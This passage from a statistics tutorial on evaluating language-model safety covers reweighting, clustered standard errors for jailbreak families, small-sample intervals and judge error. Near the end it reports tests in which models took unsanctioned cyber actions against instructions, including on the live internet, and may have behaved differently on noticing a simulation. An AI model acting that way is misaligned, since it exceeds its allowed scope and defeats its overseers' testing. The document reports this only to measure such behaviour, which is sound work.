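A's standardised rate is 6.5% and B's is 4.5%, so the estimated effect is −2.0 points, which is the true value. The variances add up to 0.707, giving a standard error of √0.707 = 0.84 points and a 95% interval from −3.65 to −0.35 points.

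This interval has a half-width of about 1.65 points, compared with 1.4 for the crude interval. About 70% of the variance comes from A's 200 adversarial prompts, because they make up a tenth of A's log but represent a quarter of the target population. If the evaluator could still run A on 200 more adversarial prompts, the half-width would fall to 1.33 points. Another 200 plain prompts would barely change it.

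### Weighting

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer from the other direction. It leaves the responses ungrouped and counts some of them more than others. Pool the two logs and let $e(x)$ be the share of prompts in category $x$ that went to B. For plain prompts this is 1,200 out of 3,000, or 0.4, and for adversarial prompts it is 800 out of 1,000, or 0.8. Each response from B gets the weight $1/e(x)$ and each response from A gets $1/(1-e(x))$. With $Y_i=1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise, $D_i=1$ if B answered and 0 if A did, and $N=4000$ responses in all, the estimates are

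$$\hat\theta_B=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{D_iY_i}{e(X_i)},\qquad \hat\theta_A=\frac1N\sum_i\frac{(1-D_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}.$$

Only one adversarial prompt in five went to A, so each of A's adversarial violations counts five times, for itself and for four prompts that A never saw:

$$\hat\theta_A=\frac{36/0.6+40/0.2}{4000}=\frac{60+200}{4000}=6.5\%,\qquad \hat\theta_B=\frac{12/0.4+120/0.8}{4000}=\frac{30+150}{4000}=4.5\%.$$

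These weights reproduce the mix of the pooled logs, which is the target mix here. For any other target, the weight is the category's share in the target divided by its share in that version's log. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses this kind of ratio to turn results on an evaluation set into an estimate for the prompts a model will receive in deployment. The method assumes that only the mix differs, and that the model behaves the same way on a given kind of prompt in evaluation and deployment.

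### The doubly robust estimator

With two categories, standardisation and weighting give identical results. The choice between them matters when the evaluator wants to adjust for many features at once, such as the language, length and topic of the prompt and the type of customer. Most combinations of features will then occur once or never, so the evaluator has to replace the simple counts with a fitted model, which may be wrong. Standardisation needs a model of the violation rate, while weighting needs a model of which version received the prompt.

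The doubly robust estimator uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. Let $\hat m_B(X_i)$ be the predicted probability that B would break the rule on prompt $i$. For version B,

$$\hat\theta_B=\frac1N\sum_i\left[\hat m_B(X_i)+\frac{D_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m_B(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The first term is the prediction for every prompt, including those that B never received. The second term is the prediction error on the prompts B received, weighted to represent the whole population. For version A, $\hat m_A$ replaces $\hat m_B$, and $(1-D_i)/(1-\hat e(X_i))$ replaces the weight.

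The running example shows the protection at work. Suppose a careless model predicts A's crude rate of 3.8% for every prompt, plain or adversarial. On the 1,800 plain prompts it expects 68.4 violations where there were 36, a miss of −32.4. On the 200 adversarial prompts it expects 7.6 where there were 40, a miss of +32.4. With the correct weights, the correction is

$$\frac{-32.4/0.6+32.4/0.2}{4000}=\frac{-54+162}{4000}=2.7\text{ points},$$

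and 3.8% plus 2.7 points is 6.5%, the right answer. Now suppose that the predictions are right (2% and 20%) but the evaluator wrongly believes that each prompt had an even chance of going to either version. The misses then add up to zero within each category, so the wrong weights have nothing to act on and the estimate is again 6.5%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the two misses cancel and the estimate falls back to the crude 3.8%. The estimator also does nothing about a confounder that appears in neither model.

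Its standard error comes from the influence function, which measures how strongly each response pulls on the estimate. For response $i$, take the square bracket in the formula for B, subtract the matching bracket for A, and subtract the estimated effect. Call the result $\hat\varphi_i$. Then

$$SE(\hat\Delta)=\frac1N\sqrt{\sum_i\hat\varphi_i^2}.$$

In the running example this gives 0.84 points, as before. A plain prompt on which A behaved well has a value of about 0.04, while an adversarial prompt on which A broke the rule has a value of about −4. After division by 4,000, that one violation moves the estimated effect by about a tenth of a point, so a wrong label on an adversarial prompt changes the estimate far more than one on a plain prompt.

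Flexible models can also partly memorise the responses they learn from. The misses on those responses are then too small, which shrinks both the correction and the standard error. Cross-fitting prevents this. The evaluator splits the prompts into, say, five groups, predicts for each group using both models fitted only on the other four, and then applies the formula to all the predictions together. Variants of one prompt should stay in the same group, or a model could still learn from a near-copy of the prompt it has to predict for.

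With cross-fitting, the usual interval is valid in large samples if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than $N^{-1/4}$. This rate is much slower than that of ordinary sampling error, and many machine-learning methods can plausibly reach it. Frauen and colleagues recommend this family of methods, known as double machine learning, for logs in which the prompt itself is the confounder. However, the guarantee applies only to large samples, and A has just 40 adversarial violations. Splitting them five ways leaves 32 for training, which is too few for a flexible model to learn much.

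### When overlap fails

If A had received no adversarial prompts, we could not estimate its 20% violation rate on them from the logs. Standardisation would leave an empty cell in the table, and weighting would divide by zero. A fitted model would still produce a number by extrapolating from the plain prompts, which is worse because readers could mistake it for an estimate based on adversarial data.

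Having only a few adversarial prompts in A's log is little better than having none. With ten, the standard error of the effect would be about 3.2 points, which is larger than the effect. A would also have an 11% chance of breaking the rule on none of the ten, in which case the formula would assign that cell zero variance and give a narrow, wrong interval. The evaluator can run A on more adversarial prompts or restrict the claim to plain prompts, where the effect is −1 point. Restricting the claim changes which effect is being estimated, so the evaluator has to state the restriction in the report.

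People often check overlap with the effective sample size,

$$ESS=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. Equal weights give the full number of responses, and a few very large weights give a small number. For A's log it is 1,600 out of 2,000, a healthy 80%. But A's standardised rate is only as precise as about 1,080 prompts drawn in the right mix would make it, because most of the violations sit among the few prompts with large weights. The formula for the effective sample size ignores where the violations are.

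Landesberg and Narayan encountered a much worse case of this problem. They had five configurations answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. One was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. The others were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration designed to be unhelpful. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every response for quality, and its scores served as the trusted labels. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, was the everyday judge.

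They then set aside all but the first configuration's responses and used those to estimate how well each of the others would have scored. All five configurations had the same prompts, so the weights only had to correct for differences in the responses they write. The weight of a logged response was the probability that the new configuration would have written exactly that text, divided by the probability that the old one would, so a response counts double if the new configuration is twice as likely to write it.

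For the three configurations that really differed from the logged one, the raw effective sample size was below 1%, so a handful of responses carried nearly all the weight. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but the reweighted logs still put only 47% of pairs of configurations in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Landesberg and Narayan had expected smoothing to fix the estimates. Generating fresh responses and scoring them with the corrected cheap judge put 94% of pairs in the right order. A doubly robust combination of fresh responses and logs also got 94%, so adding the logs did not improve the ordering.

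A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If the evaluator set every weight to 1, the effective sample size would be 100% of the actual one, but the estimate for the new configuration would just be the old configuration's score. Smoothing makes the weights more even, which moves the estimate toward that score. It can't supply responses that the old configuration never wrote.

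Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure mainly to poor coverage. For each new configuration, they defined a region of typical responses containing 90% of what it writes, and found that only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell inside it. They calculate that the mismatch raises the smallest achievable standard error by a factor of 24 to 61. Most of that increase comes from how differently the two configurations spread their responses within the region, because in their formula a share of 19% raises the error only about twofold. Unreliable probabilities also contributed. The clone was the same model, so its weights should all have been nearly equal, but its raw effective sample size was only 26%. Landesberg and Narayan say that they can't separate the two causes.

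The study is a preprint, and its trusted labels come from GPT-5, so the 94% measures agreement with that model and might be lower against human labels. GPT-5's labels are less likely to explain the failure of the logs, because better labels would not have fixed the weights or added the missing responses. Landesberg and Narayan think that reweighting responses may still work where outputs are short, such as a choice among a few tools, or where the new version is nearly identical to the old one. The running example is much easier because its logs already contain B's responses, and the weights only have to correct the shares of two kinds of prompt.

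## Standard errors for related and unequal responses

The standard error of 0.84 points in the running example assumes that the responses are unrelated. Attack prompts seldom are, because an attacker usually writes many versions of the same idea. Suppose that the 200 adversarial prompts in A's log turn out to be 20 rewordings of each of ten jailbreaks, and that the evaluator can replay all of them through B. Each jailbreak and its rewordings form a prompt family:

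| Family | A's violations | B's violations | Only A broke the rule | Only B broke the rule | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 18 | 8 | −10 |

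On adversarial prompts, A's violation rate is 20% and B's is 15%, so the estimated effect is −5 points. The width of its confidence interval depends heavily on which formula the evaluator uses.

### Simple and paired differences

If A and B had answered two separate sets of 200 unrelated prompts, their variances would add up:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{200}+\frac{0.15\times0.85}{200}}=3.79\text{ points}.$$

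The 95% interval would run from −12.4 to +2.4 points.

Here both versions answered the same prompts, so the evaluator can work with the difference on each one. Let $d_i$ be B's result minus A's on prompt $i$. It is −1 on the 18 prompts where only A broke the rule, +1 on the 8 where only B did, and 0 on the other 174. The paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}=\frac{\sqrt{25.5}}{200}=2.52\text{ points},$$

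and the interval shrinks to between −9.9 and −0.1. The gain comes from prompts that are hard for both versions. They add to the variance of each rate but cancel in the difference. In terms of the two separate standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the versions' results,

$$SE_{\text{paired}}^2=SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B,$$

and $r$ is about 0.56 here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the paper behind Anthropic's recipe for intervals, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing wherever it is practicable. (Miller's worked example understates the gain. For two models with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the paper says that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

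### Unequal variances and the sandwich

The variance of a yes-or-no result depends on its rate. For version A, it is 0.0196 on plain prompts, where the rate is 2%, and 0.16 on adversarial prompts, where the rate is 20%. Statisticians call this unequal variance heteroskedasticity. Ordinary regression software calculates standard errors as if all responses had the same variance, so they can be badly wrong when the groups also differ in size.

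Suppose the evaluator asks how much more often A breaks the rule on adversarial prompts than on plain ones. The answer from A's log is 18 points. Ordinary regression averages the two variances over all 2,000 responses, most of which are plain, and reports a standard error of 1.37 points. The correct figure is 2.85, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 adversarial prompts. (This still treats the prompts as unrelated.)

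The sandwich estimator avoids the assumption of equal variance by using each response's own squared residual, the gap between the observed result and the model's prediction. In matrix form,

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\beta)=(X'X)^{-1}\left(\sum_i \hat u_i^2\,x_ix_i'\right)(X'X)^{-1}.$$

Here $x_i$ lists the features of response $i$ (such as whether the prompt was adversarial), $X$ stacks those lists into a table, and $\hat u_i$ is the residual. The name "sandwich" comes from the middle term, the "meat", which sits between two identical slices of "bread". For a comparison of two rates, the expression reduces to $p(1-p)/n$ for one group plus the same for the other, so the simple formula for a difference already gives a robust standard error. The matrix form is needed when a regression adjusts for several features at once.

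### Related responses and the cluster-robust version

The paired standard error of 2.52 points treats the 200 differences as 200 separate pieces of evidence. But B improved on A by six violations in the first family and did worse by three in the last, so the rewordings of one jailbreak tend to move together. The cluster-robust estimator adds up the residuals within each family before squaring them:

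$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Bigl(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Bigr)^2}.$$

If residuals in a family are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the result is close to the paired formula. If they share a sign, they add up and the standard error grows. With an average difference of −0.05 per prompt, the differences in a family of 20 should total −1. The ten families depart from that total by −5, −3, −2, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The squares sum to 62, so the standard error is $\sqrt{62}/200$, or 3.94 points. The interval runs from −12.7 to +2.7 points, which includes zero, so the evaluator can no longer say that B is safer on adversarial prompts.

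Pairing still reduces the standard error of the effect. The clustered standard errors are 6.96 points for A's rate and 3.39 points for B's. If the versions had been tested on different families with the same spread, the standard error of the effect would have been about 7.7 points, nearly twice as large.

Miller brought this technique into model evaluation from the social sciences and measured its effect on three question sets, using results from Anthropic's models:

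| Question set | What the related questions share | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A ratio of 3.05 means that the variance is 9.3 times as large, so those questions are as informative as about 1,030 unrelated ones. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow. RACE-H also groups its questions by passage, but there the correction hardly changes the interval, so an evaluator can't tell from the grouping alone how much the correction will widen an interval.

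For clusters of equal size $m$, the variance of a rate grows by roughly

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses in the same cluster. A's adversarial results have a $\rho$ of about 0.3, and with 20 prompts per family the variance is 6.7 times the simple one. In terms of precision, A's 200 adversarial prompts are worth about 30 unrelated prompts.

Repeated runs of one prompt are a cluster too. Miller warns that pooling all the answers as if they were independent gives an inconsistent standard error, which stays wrong however much data there is. Averaging each prompt's runs first, or clustering by prompt, avoids this. More runs can't make up for having too few prompts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* fitted its curves to five trials of each of 30 competition problems, and its intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide because they include the uncertainty from having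 only 30 problems.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to make repeated runs agree. Suppose the probability that a single answer is correct is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of one answer per question was already 1/4, so the evaluator gains no precision and can no longer reduce the variance by running each question again. Lowering the temperature also changes the model being measured.

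### Choosing the cluster

The cluster is the unit that researchers would sample anew if they repeated the study. If they would collect new jailbreaks, the cluster is the jailbreak family. If these ten families are the only ones of interest, the differences between them are part of the effect being estimated. The standard error then includes only the variation within each family, and in the example it falls to about 2.4 points.

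When groups are nested, the evaluator should cluster at the highest level that a repeat of the evaluation would redraw. If one attacker wrote several families and a repeat would recruit new attackers, the attacker is the cluster. Clustering by attacker accounts for correlation between families and between repeated runs, but it leaves fewer clusters, which creates other problems.

Sometimes the groups cross instead. Suppose that 20 attackers each wrote one rewording of each of the ten jailbreaks. Results may be related within a jailbreak and also within an attacker, since a skilled attacker does better with all ten. Two-way clustering computes the variance both ways and subtracts the part it has counted twice:

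$$V=V_{\text{family}}+V_{\text{attacker}}-V_{\text{both}}.$$

The last term is the variance when only responses that share both a family and an attacker are clustered. Each such pair has one prompt here, so this term equals the paired variance. If clustering by attacker gave a standard error of 3 points, the combined variance would be 15.5 + 9.0 − 6.4 = 18.1 squared points and the standard error would be 4.3 points. The subtraction can make the estimated variance negative in small samples.

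The same formula works for prompt family and run when something about a run, such as the day's server settings, affects every response in it. But it needs a fair number of runs. Three runs on three days give only three run clusters, which is too few for a useful estimate. Running A and B side by side each day is more reliable than trying to measure the shared disturbance afterwards, because the disturbance mostly cancels in the comparison.

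### Too few clusters

The sandwich estimator needs many clusters, even when there are many responses. With few clusters, it is too small on average, because the mean is estimated from the same data, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors. It is also erratic, since one unusual family can dominate the sum. If the family totals are roughly normal and the families are equal in size, the uncorrected formula with a multiplier of 1.96 gives a "95%" interval that contains the true value about 90% of the time with ten families and about 85% with five.

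For responses that are unequal but unrelated, the usual small-sample correction is HC3. It divides each squared residual by $(1-h_i)^2$, where $h_i$ is the leverage, a measure of how strongly response $i$ pulls its own prediction towards itself. In a comparison of group rates, each response's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. The correction raises the standard error by 11% for a category with ten responses, but by only 0.1% for one with 1,000. If a category has a single response, that response has a leverage of 1 and the formula divides by zero.

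CR2 corrects for clusters by multiplying the residuals in cluster $c$ by $(I-H_{cc})^{-1/2}$, where $H_{cc}$ contains the leverages of the responses in that cluster on themselves and on each other. This would remove the bias exactly if responses were unrelated and equally variable. Bell and McCaffrey published it for survey data in 2002, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning language-model evaluations, cites their work. With $G$ clusters of equal size and a simple average, CR2 multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$. In the example, this factor is 10/9, which raises the standard error from 3.94 to 4.15 points.

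A variance estimated from ten families is itself uncertain, so the evaluator should also replace the multiplier 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution. For equal families the degrees of freedom are $G-1$, here 9, and the multiplier is 2.26. Bell and McCaffrey's method also handles unequal families, for which the degrees of freedom can be far below $G-1$. If one family supplied half the prompts and the other nine shared the rest equally, the degrees of freedom would drop to about 3.2 and the multiplier would rise to about 3.

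| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 3.79 | −12.4 to +2.4 |
| Paired | 2.52 | −9.9 to −0.1 |
| Paired and clustered | 3.94 | −12.7 to +2.7 |
| Paired and clustered, with CR2 and 9 degrees of freedom | 4.15 | −14.4 to +4.4 |

The grouping affects the original comparison of the two logs even more, because the responses there aren't paired. Suppose the 800 adversarial prompts in B's log come from 40 families and the grouping doubles their variance. The standard error of the standardised effect then rises from 0.84 to about 1.9 points, and the interval widens from (−3.65, −0.35) to about (−6.2, +2.2). A's ten jailbreaks account for almost all of the increase. Elsewhere, the running example treats its responses as unrelated to keep the arithmetic simple.

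Resampling whole clusters, or the related "wild" bootstrap, is another way to handle a small number of them.

### Few prompts or few violations

Every interval so far relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested how well this holds for small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 datasets at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

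With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation covered the true value 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Coverage was worse in smaller datasets. It was also too low for paired comparisons and for clustered questions, even with clustered standard errors. The ordinary bootstrap also did poorly. Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage throughout, as did the Wilson interval for a single rate.

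The size of the Bayesian intervals' advantage depends partly on the simulation's design. Their prior makes every success rate equally likely, and the simulation drew its rates the same way, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval. The clustered test was also severe, because the average correlation within a cluster in their model works out to about 0.6, double that of A's jailbreak families.

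For safety evaluations, though, 92.5% overstates the normal interval's coverage, because it averages over true rates from 0 to 100% and violation rates are usually near zero. With 100 prompts, coverage is about 87% at a true rate of 2% and about 63% at a true rate of 1%. When the interval misses the true rate, it is nearly always because the sample contains no violations, which makes both the estimated standard error and the interval's width zero.

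The Wilson interval fixes this by asking which true rates $p$ are compatible with the observed rate $\hat p$, using the standard error that each $p$ would imply:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

The exact or Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent responses and is usually wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval with an even prior takes the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, where $k$ is the number of violations. The results for 100 prompts are:

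| Interval | No violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.0% to 3.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Exact | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

When there are no violations in $n$ prompts, the upper end of the exact 95% interval is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. A one-sided 95% upper limit is often approximated as $3/n$, which gives 3% for 100 prompts. The Bayesian interval can't include zero if it cuts 2.5% off each end, so an upper limit is the more sensible summary when there are no violations.

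For an effect, Newcombe's hybrid interval combines two Wilson intervals. If the Wilson limits are $(l_A,u_A)$ and $(l_B,u_B)$, the limits of the effect are

$$\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(\hat p_B-l_B)^2+(u_A-\hat p_A)^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\hat\Delta+\sqrt{(u_B-\hat p_B)^2+(\hat p_A-l_A)^2}.$$

Suppose A breaks the rule on 5 of 100 prompts and B on none of another 100. The normal interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −9.3 to −0.7 points, but it treats B's rate as known to be exactly zero. Newcombe's interval runs from −11.2 to −0.3. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to draw a few thousand pairs of rates from the two beta distributions and take the middle 95% of the differences, which is easier to program.

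Recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how much these choices matter. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that one model finished AISI's hardest simulated network test in 12 out of 12 runs and the other in 11 out of 11. The normal-approximation interval is 100% to 100% for both models, while the exact intervals start at about 74% and 72%. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended, which made the test easier, and no interval computed from these counts accounts for that.

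AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a measure closer to a violation rate, namely how often models took unsanctioned action during a simulated cyber evaluation, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

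A confidence interval depends on the number of runs as well as the percentages, and the rounded percentages limit what that number could be. If Astra and Sol had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both figures is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Newcombe's interval for the 22.9-point difference would then run from about 8 to 38 points. That would be good evidence that Astra's rate is higher, but the size of the difference would remain uncertain. If GPT-5.5's zero attacks also came from 48 runs, they would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%, so GPT-5.5 might be no better than Sol. More runs would narrow these intervals, but runs that share a scenario would be related, which would widen them. Help Net Security reports that AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The intervals don't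 account for this possible bias.

AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in an incident dated July 2026. The Wilson interval for that rate is 4.5% to 14.4%, which applies to repeats of this challenge with the same mix of models. It doesn't extend to cyber challenges in general, because all the runs form one cluster and variation between challenges can't be estimated from a single challenge.

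### Mixed models

The sandwich leaves the relation between responses unspecified and measures its effect on the total. Mixed models describe that relation explicitly. A simple one for two versions and many prompt families is

$$\log\frac{p_{ic}}{1-p_{ic}}=\alpha+\beta D_i+u_c,\qquad u_c\sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $p_{ic}$ is the probability of a violation on response $i$ in family $c$, $D_i$ is 1 for version B and 0 for A, and $u_c$ makes some families harder than others. Because $\beta$ is a difference in log-odds within a family, the evaluator has to average the predicted probabilities over the families to get back to an effect in percentage points.

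Keller and colleagues fitted models of this type to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the estimates were close to the simple averages and the intervals were narrower. The fitted models also separate between-prompt variance from within-prompt variance. On two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, the language models averaged about 83%. According to NIST, their answers to a given question were more consistent on the table-reading task than on the formal fallacies task, but their scores varied more between the table questions. For greater precision, an evaluator should therefore add questions to the table-reading task, while repeated runs would help more on the formal fallacies task.

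The narrower intervals require assumptions about how the differences between questions are distributed. NIST says that these intervals depend on a well-specified model, though fitting one also gives some ways to check it. The sandwich estimator needs fewer assumptions but more clusters.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a Bayesian version meant for complex evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each. It can nest repeated runs within questions, questions within topics and topics within domains. Its main mechanism is partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where there is least data. With an average violation rate of 20% and a within-family correlation of 0.3, a simple version of this calculation moves a family with 14 violations in 20 responses from 70% to 65%, and a family with 3 violations in 3 responses from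 100% to the same 65%.

Partial pooling stabilises estimates from small samples, but it assumes that the groups are broadly alike and that the chosen distributions and priors are reasonable. This is a particular concern in safety evaluations. If one jailbreak always works but the evaluator has tried it only three times, pooling will pull its estimated success rate toward the lower rates of the other jailbreaks. Results far from the rest therefore deserve more tests before they are pooled.

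A claim that two models are equivalent requires a confidence interval for the difference between them that lies wholly within a range too small to matter. Luettgau and colleagues also list, as an advantage of intervals over significance tests, that fully overlapping intervals support a claim of equivalence. That rule is unsafe because two models tested on five prompts each will have wide intervals that overlap almost completely whether or not the models differ.

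The clustered sandwich estimator is easier to use and defend when there are dozens of families and the effect is simple. With only a handful of families or several layers of grouping, a mixed model makes better use of the data, provided the evaluator reports how much the result changes under other reasonable assumptions.

### What "robust" leaves out

The econometrician Halbert White showed in 1982 that when someone fits the wrong statistical model to a large sample, the estimate settles on the value that makes that model fit as well as it can. The sandwich estimator gives the correct variance around that value, but the value may not be the one the investigator wanted to estimate.

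In the running example, suppose the evaluator fits a linear regression of violations on version and prompt category, and forgets that the effect may differ between categories. The regression weights the categories by how evenly each was split between A and B. Plain prompts get 720 units of weight (3,000 × 0.4 × 0.6) and adversarial prompts get 160 (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the estimate is

$$\frac{720\times(-1)+160\times(-5)}{880}=-1.73\text{ points}.$$

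The target is −2. A robust standard error correctly describes the sampling error around −1.73, and with enough data the interval will exclude the target.

David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, made this a general criticism in 2006. He argued that the sandwich adds little when the model is nearly right, because the ordinary standard errors are then nearly right too, and that when the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich gives a sound measure of uncertainty for an estimate of the wrong thing. The argument is strongest for complex regressions whose coefficients have no meaning unless the model holds. It is weaker for a standardised difference in violation rates, which is well defined whatever process produced the responses. The sandwich is useful there because unequal variances and related responses make the ordinary standard error wrong even though the estimate is fine.

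Freedman's warning applies to both confounding and scorer error. The interval for the crude comparison of the two logs already used the robust formula, and it still excluded the true effect. A robust interval around a biased flagged rate is also centred on the wrong value. Clustering does not move the centre of either interval, although it may widen the interval enough that it happens to include the true value.

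## How scorer errors change an effect and its interval

So far, we have calculated every interval for the running example as if the violation counts were correct. In practice, an evaluator has only the scorer's labels, and errors in them can shrink the estimated effect or reverse its sign.

### From the violation rate to the flagged rate

A scorer flags the violations it catches, plus some harmless responses by mistake. With sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and violation rate $\theta$, the flagged rate is

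$$f = Se\,\theta+(1-Sp)(1-\theta) = (1-Sp)+J\theta,$$

where $J = Se+Sp-1$ is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that carries no information. The second form is a straight line. With no violations at all, the scorer still flags a share $1-Sp$ of the responses, and each extra point of true violations adds $J$ points to the flagged rate.

Suppose the scorer in the running example has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so $J$ is 0.85. On the target mix of three plain prompts to one adversarial prompt, A's violation rate of 6.5% becomes a flagged rate of 10.5%, and B's 4.5% becomes 8.8%, with false alarms making up more than half of B's flags.

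The same scorer can overstate a low violation rate and understate a high one. False alarms and misses balance when

$$\theta=\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)},$$

which is one third for this scorer. Below that, the flagged rate is too high.

The false positive rate in the formula is the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked an automated judge on 270 responses and found 26 misses and 10 false alarms. The paper lists a "false positive rate" of 3.7%, which is 10 out of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that only about 75 of the responses were harmless, so the rate to use is about 13%. The judge also missed about 13% of true violations. The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, but with these error rates the judge would understate the violation rate only where more than half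 the responses are violations. About 72% of the checked sample were violations, but the same judge would overstate the rate on a set where less than half are.

### Equal errors shrink the effect

If the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the term $1-Sp$ cancels in the comparison:

$$f_B-f_A=J(\theta_B-\theta_A).$$

The true effect of −2 points therefore appears as −1.7 points on average. The standard error rises from 0.84 to 1.05 points because the flagged rates are closer to 50% than the true violation rates are, so they vary more between samples. The typical 95% interval runs from −3.8 to +0.4, while a perfect scorer would give −3.65 to −0.35. The evaluator can no longer conclude that B is safer than A. Restoring the perfect scorer's ratio of effect to standard error would take about 2.2 times as many prompts.

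At this sample size, the interval still contains −2 in about 94% of studies, because the bias of 0.3 points is small compared with the sampling error. With ten times as many prompts, that share falls to about 85%.

*RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of workplace hazards, gives the usual epidemiological rule that equal errors nearly always bias an effect towards zero. The rule can fail when the scorer is better on some prompts than on others. Suppose $J$ is 0.9 on plain prompts and 0.6 on adversarial ones, for both versions. If a new version is 1 point worse on plain prompts and 4 points better on adversarial prompts, the true effect on the target mix is −0.25 points, but the flagged rates differ by about +0.08 points because the scorer shrinks the improvement more than the deterioration.

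*SARSteer* relies on the usual rule. It argues that, because its judge mostly made false alarms, the true improvement from its safeguard is, if anything, larger than the measured one. The counts in its human check give a $J$ of about 0.85, so if the judge's error rates were the same with and without the safeguard, the measured improvement would be about 15% smaller than the true one. But the published counts pool the responses with and without the safeguard, so we can't tell from them whether the error rates were the same. If the safeguard led to fewer refusals of the kind that triggers false alarms, some of the measured improvement would not be real.

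### Why specificity dominates when violations are rare

When violations are rare, the scorer has many harmless responses it could wrongly flag and few violations it could miss. The resulting errors distort ratios most. B's true violation rate is 31% lower than A's, but its flagged rate is only 16% lower.

The same problem arises when researchers match names to death records, since they can miss real deaths or match the wrong person. Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, work through a case with the running example's error rates. One group has a true event rate of 10% and the other 5%, so the true ratio is 2, but the observed ratio is 1.46. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only to 1.49. Perfect specificity would restore it to 2 whatever the sensitivity, provided the sensitivity was the same in both groups. (The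 difference would still shrink, to 90% of its true size here.)

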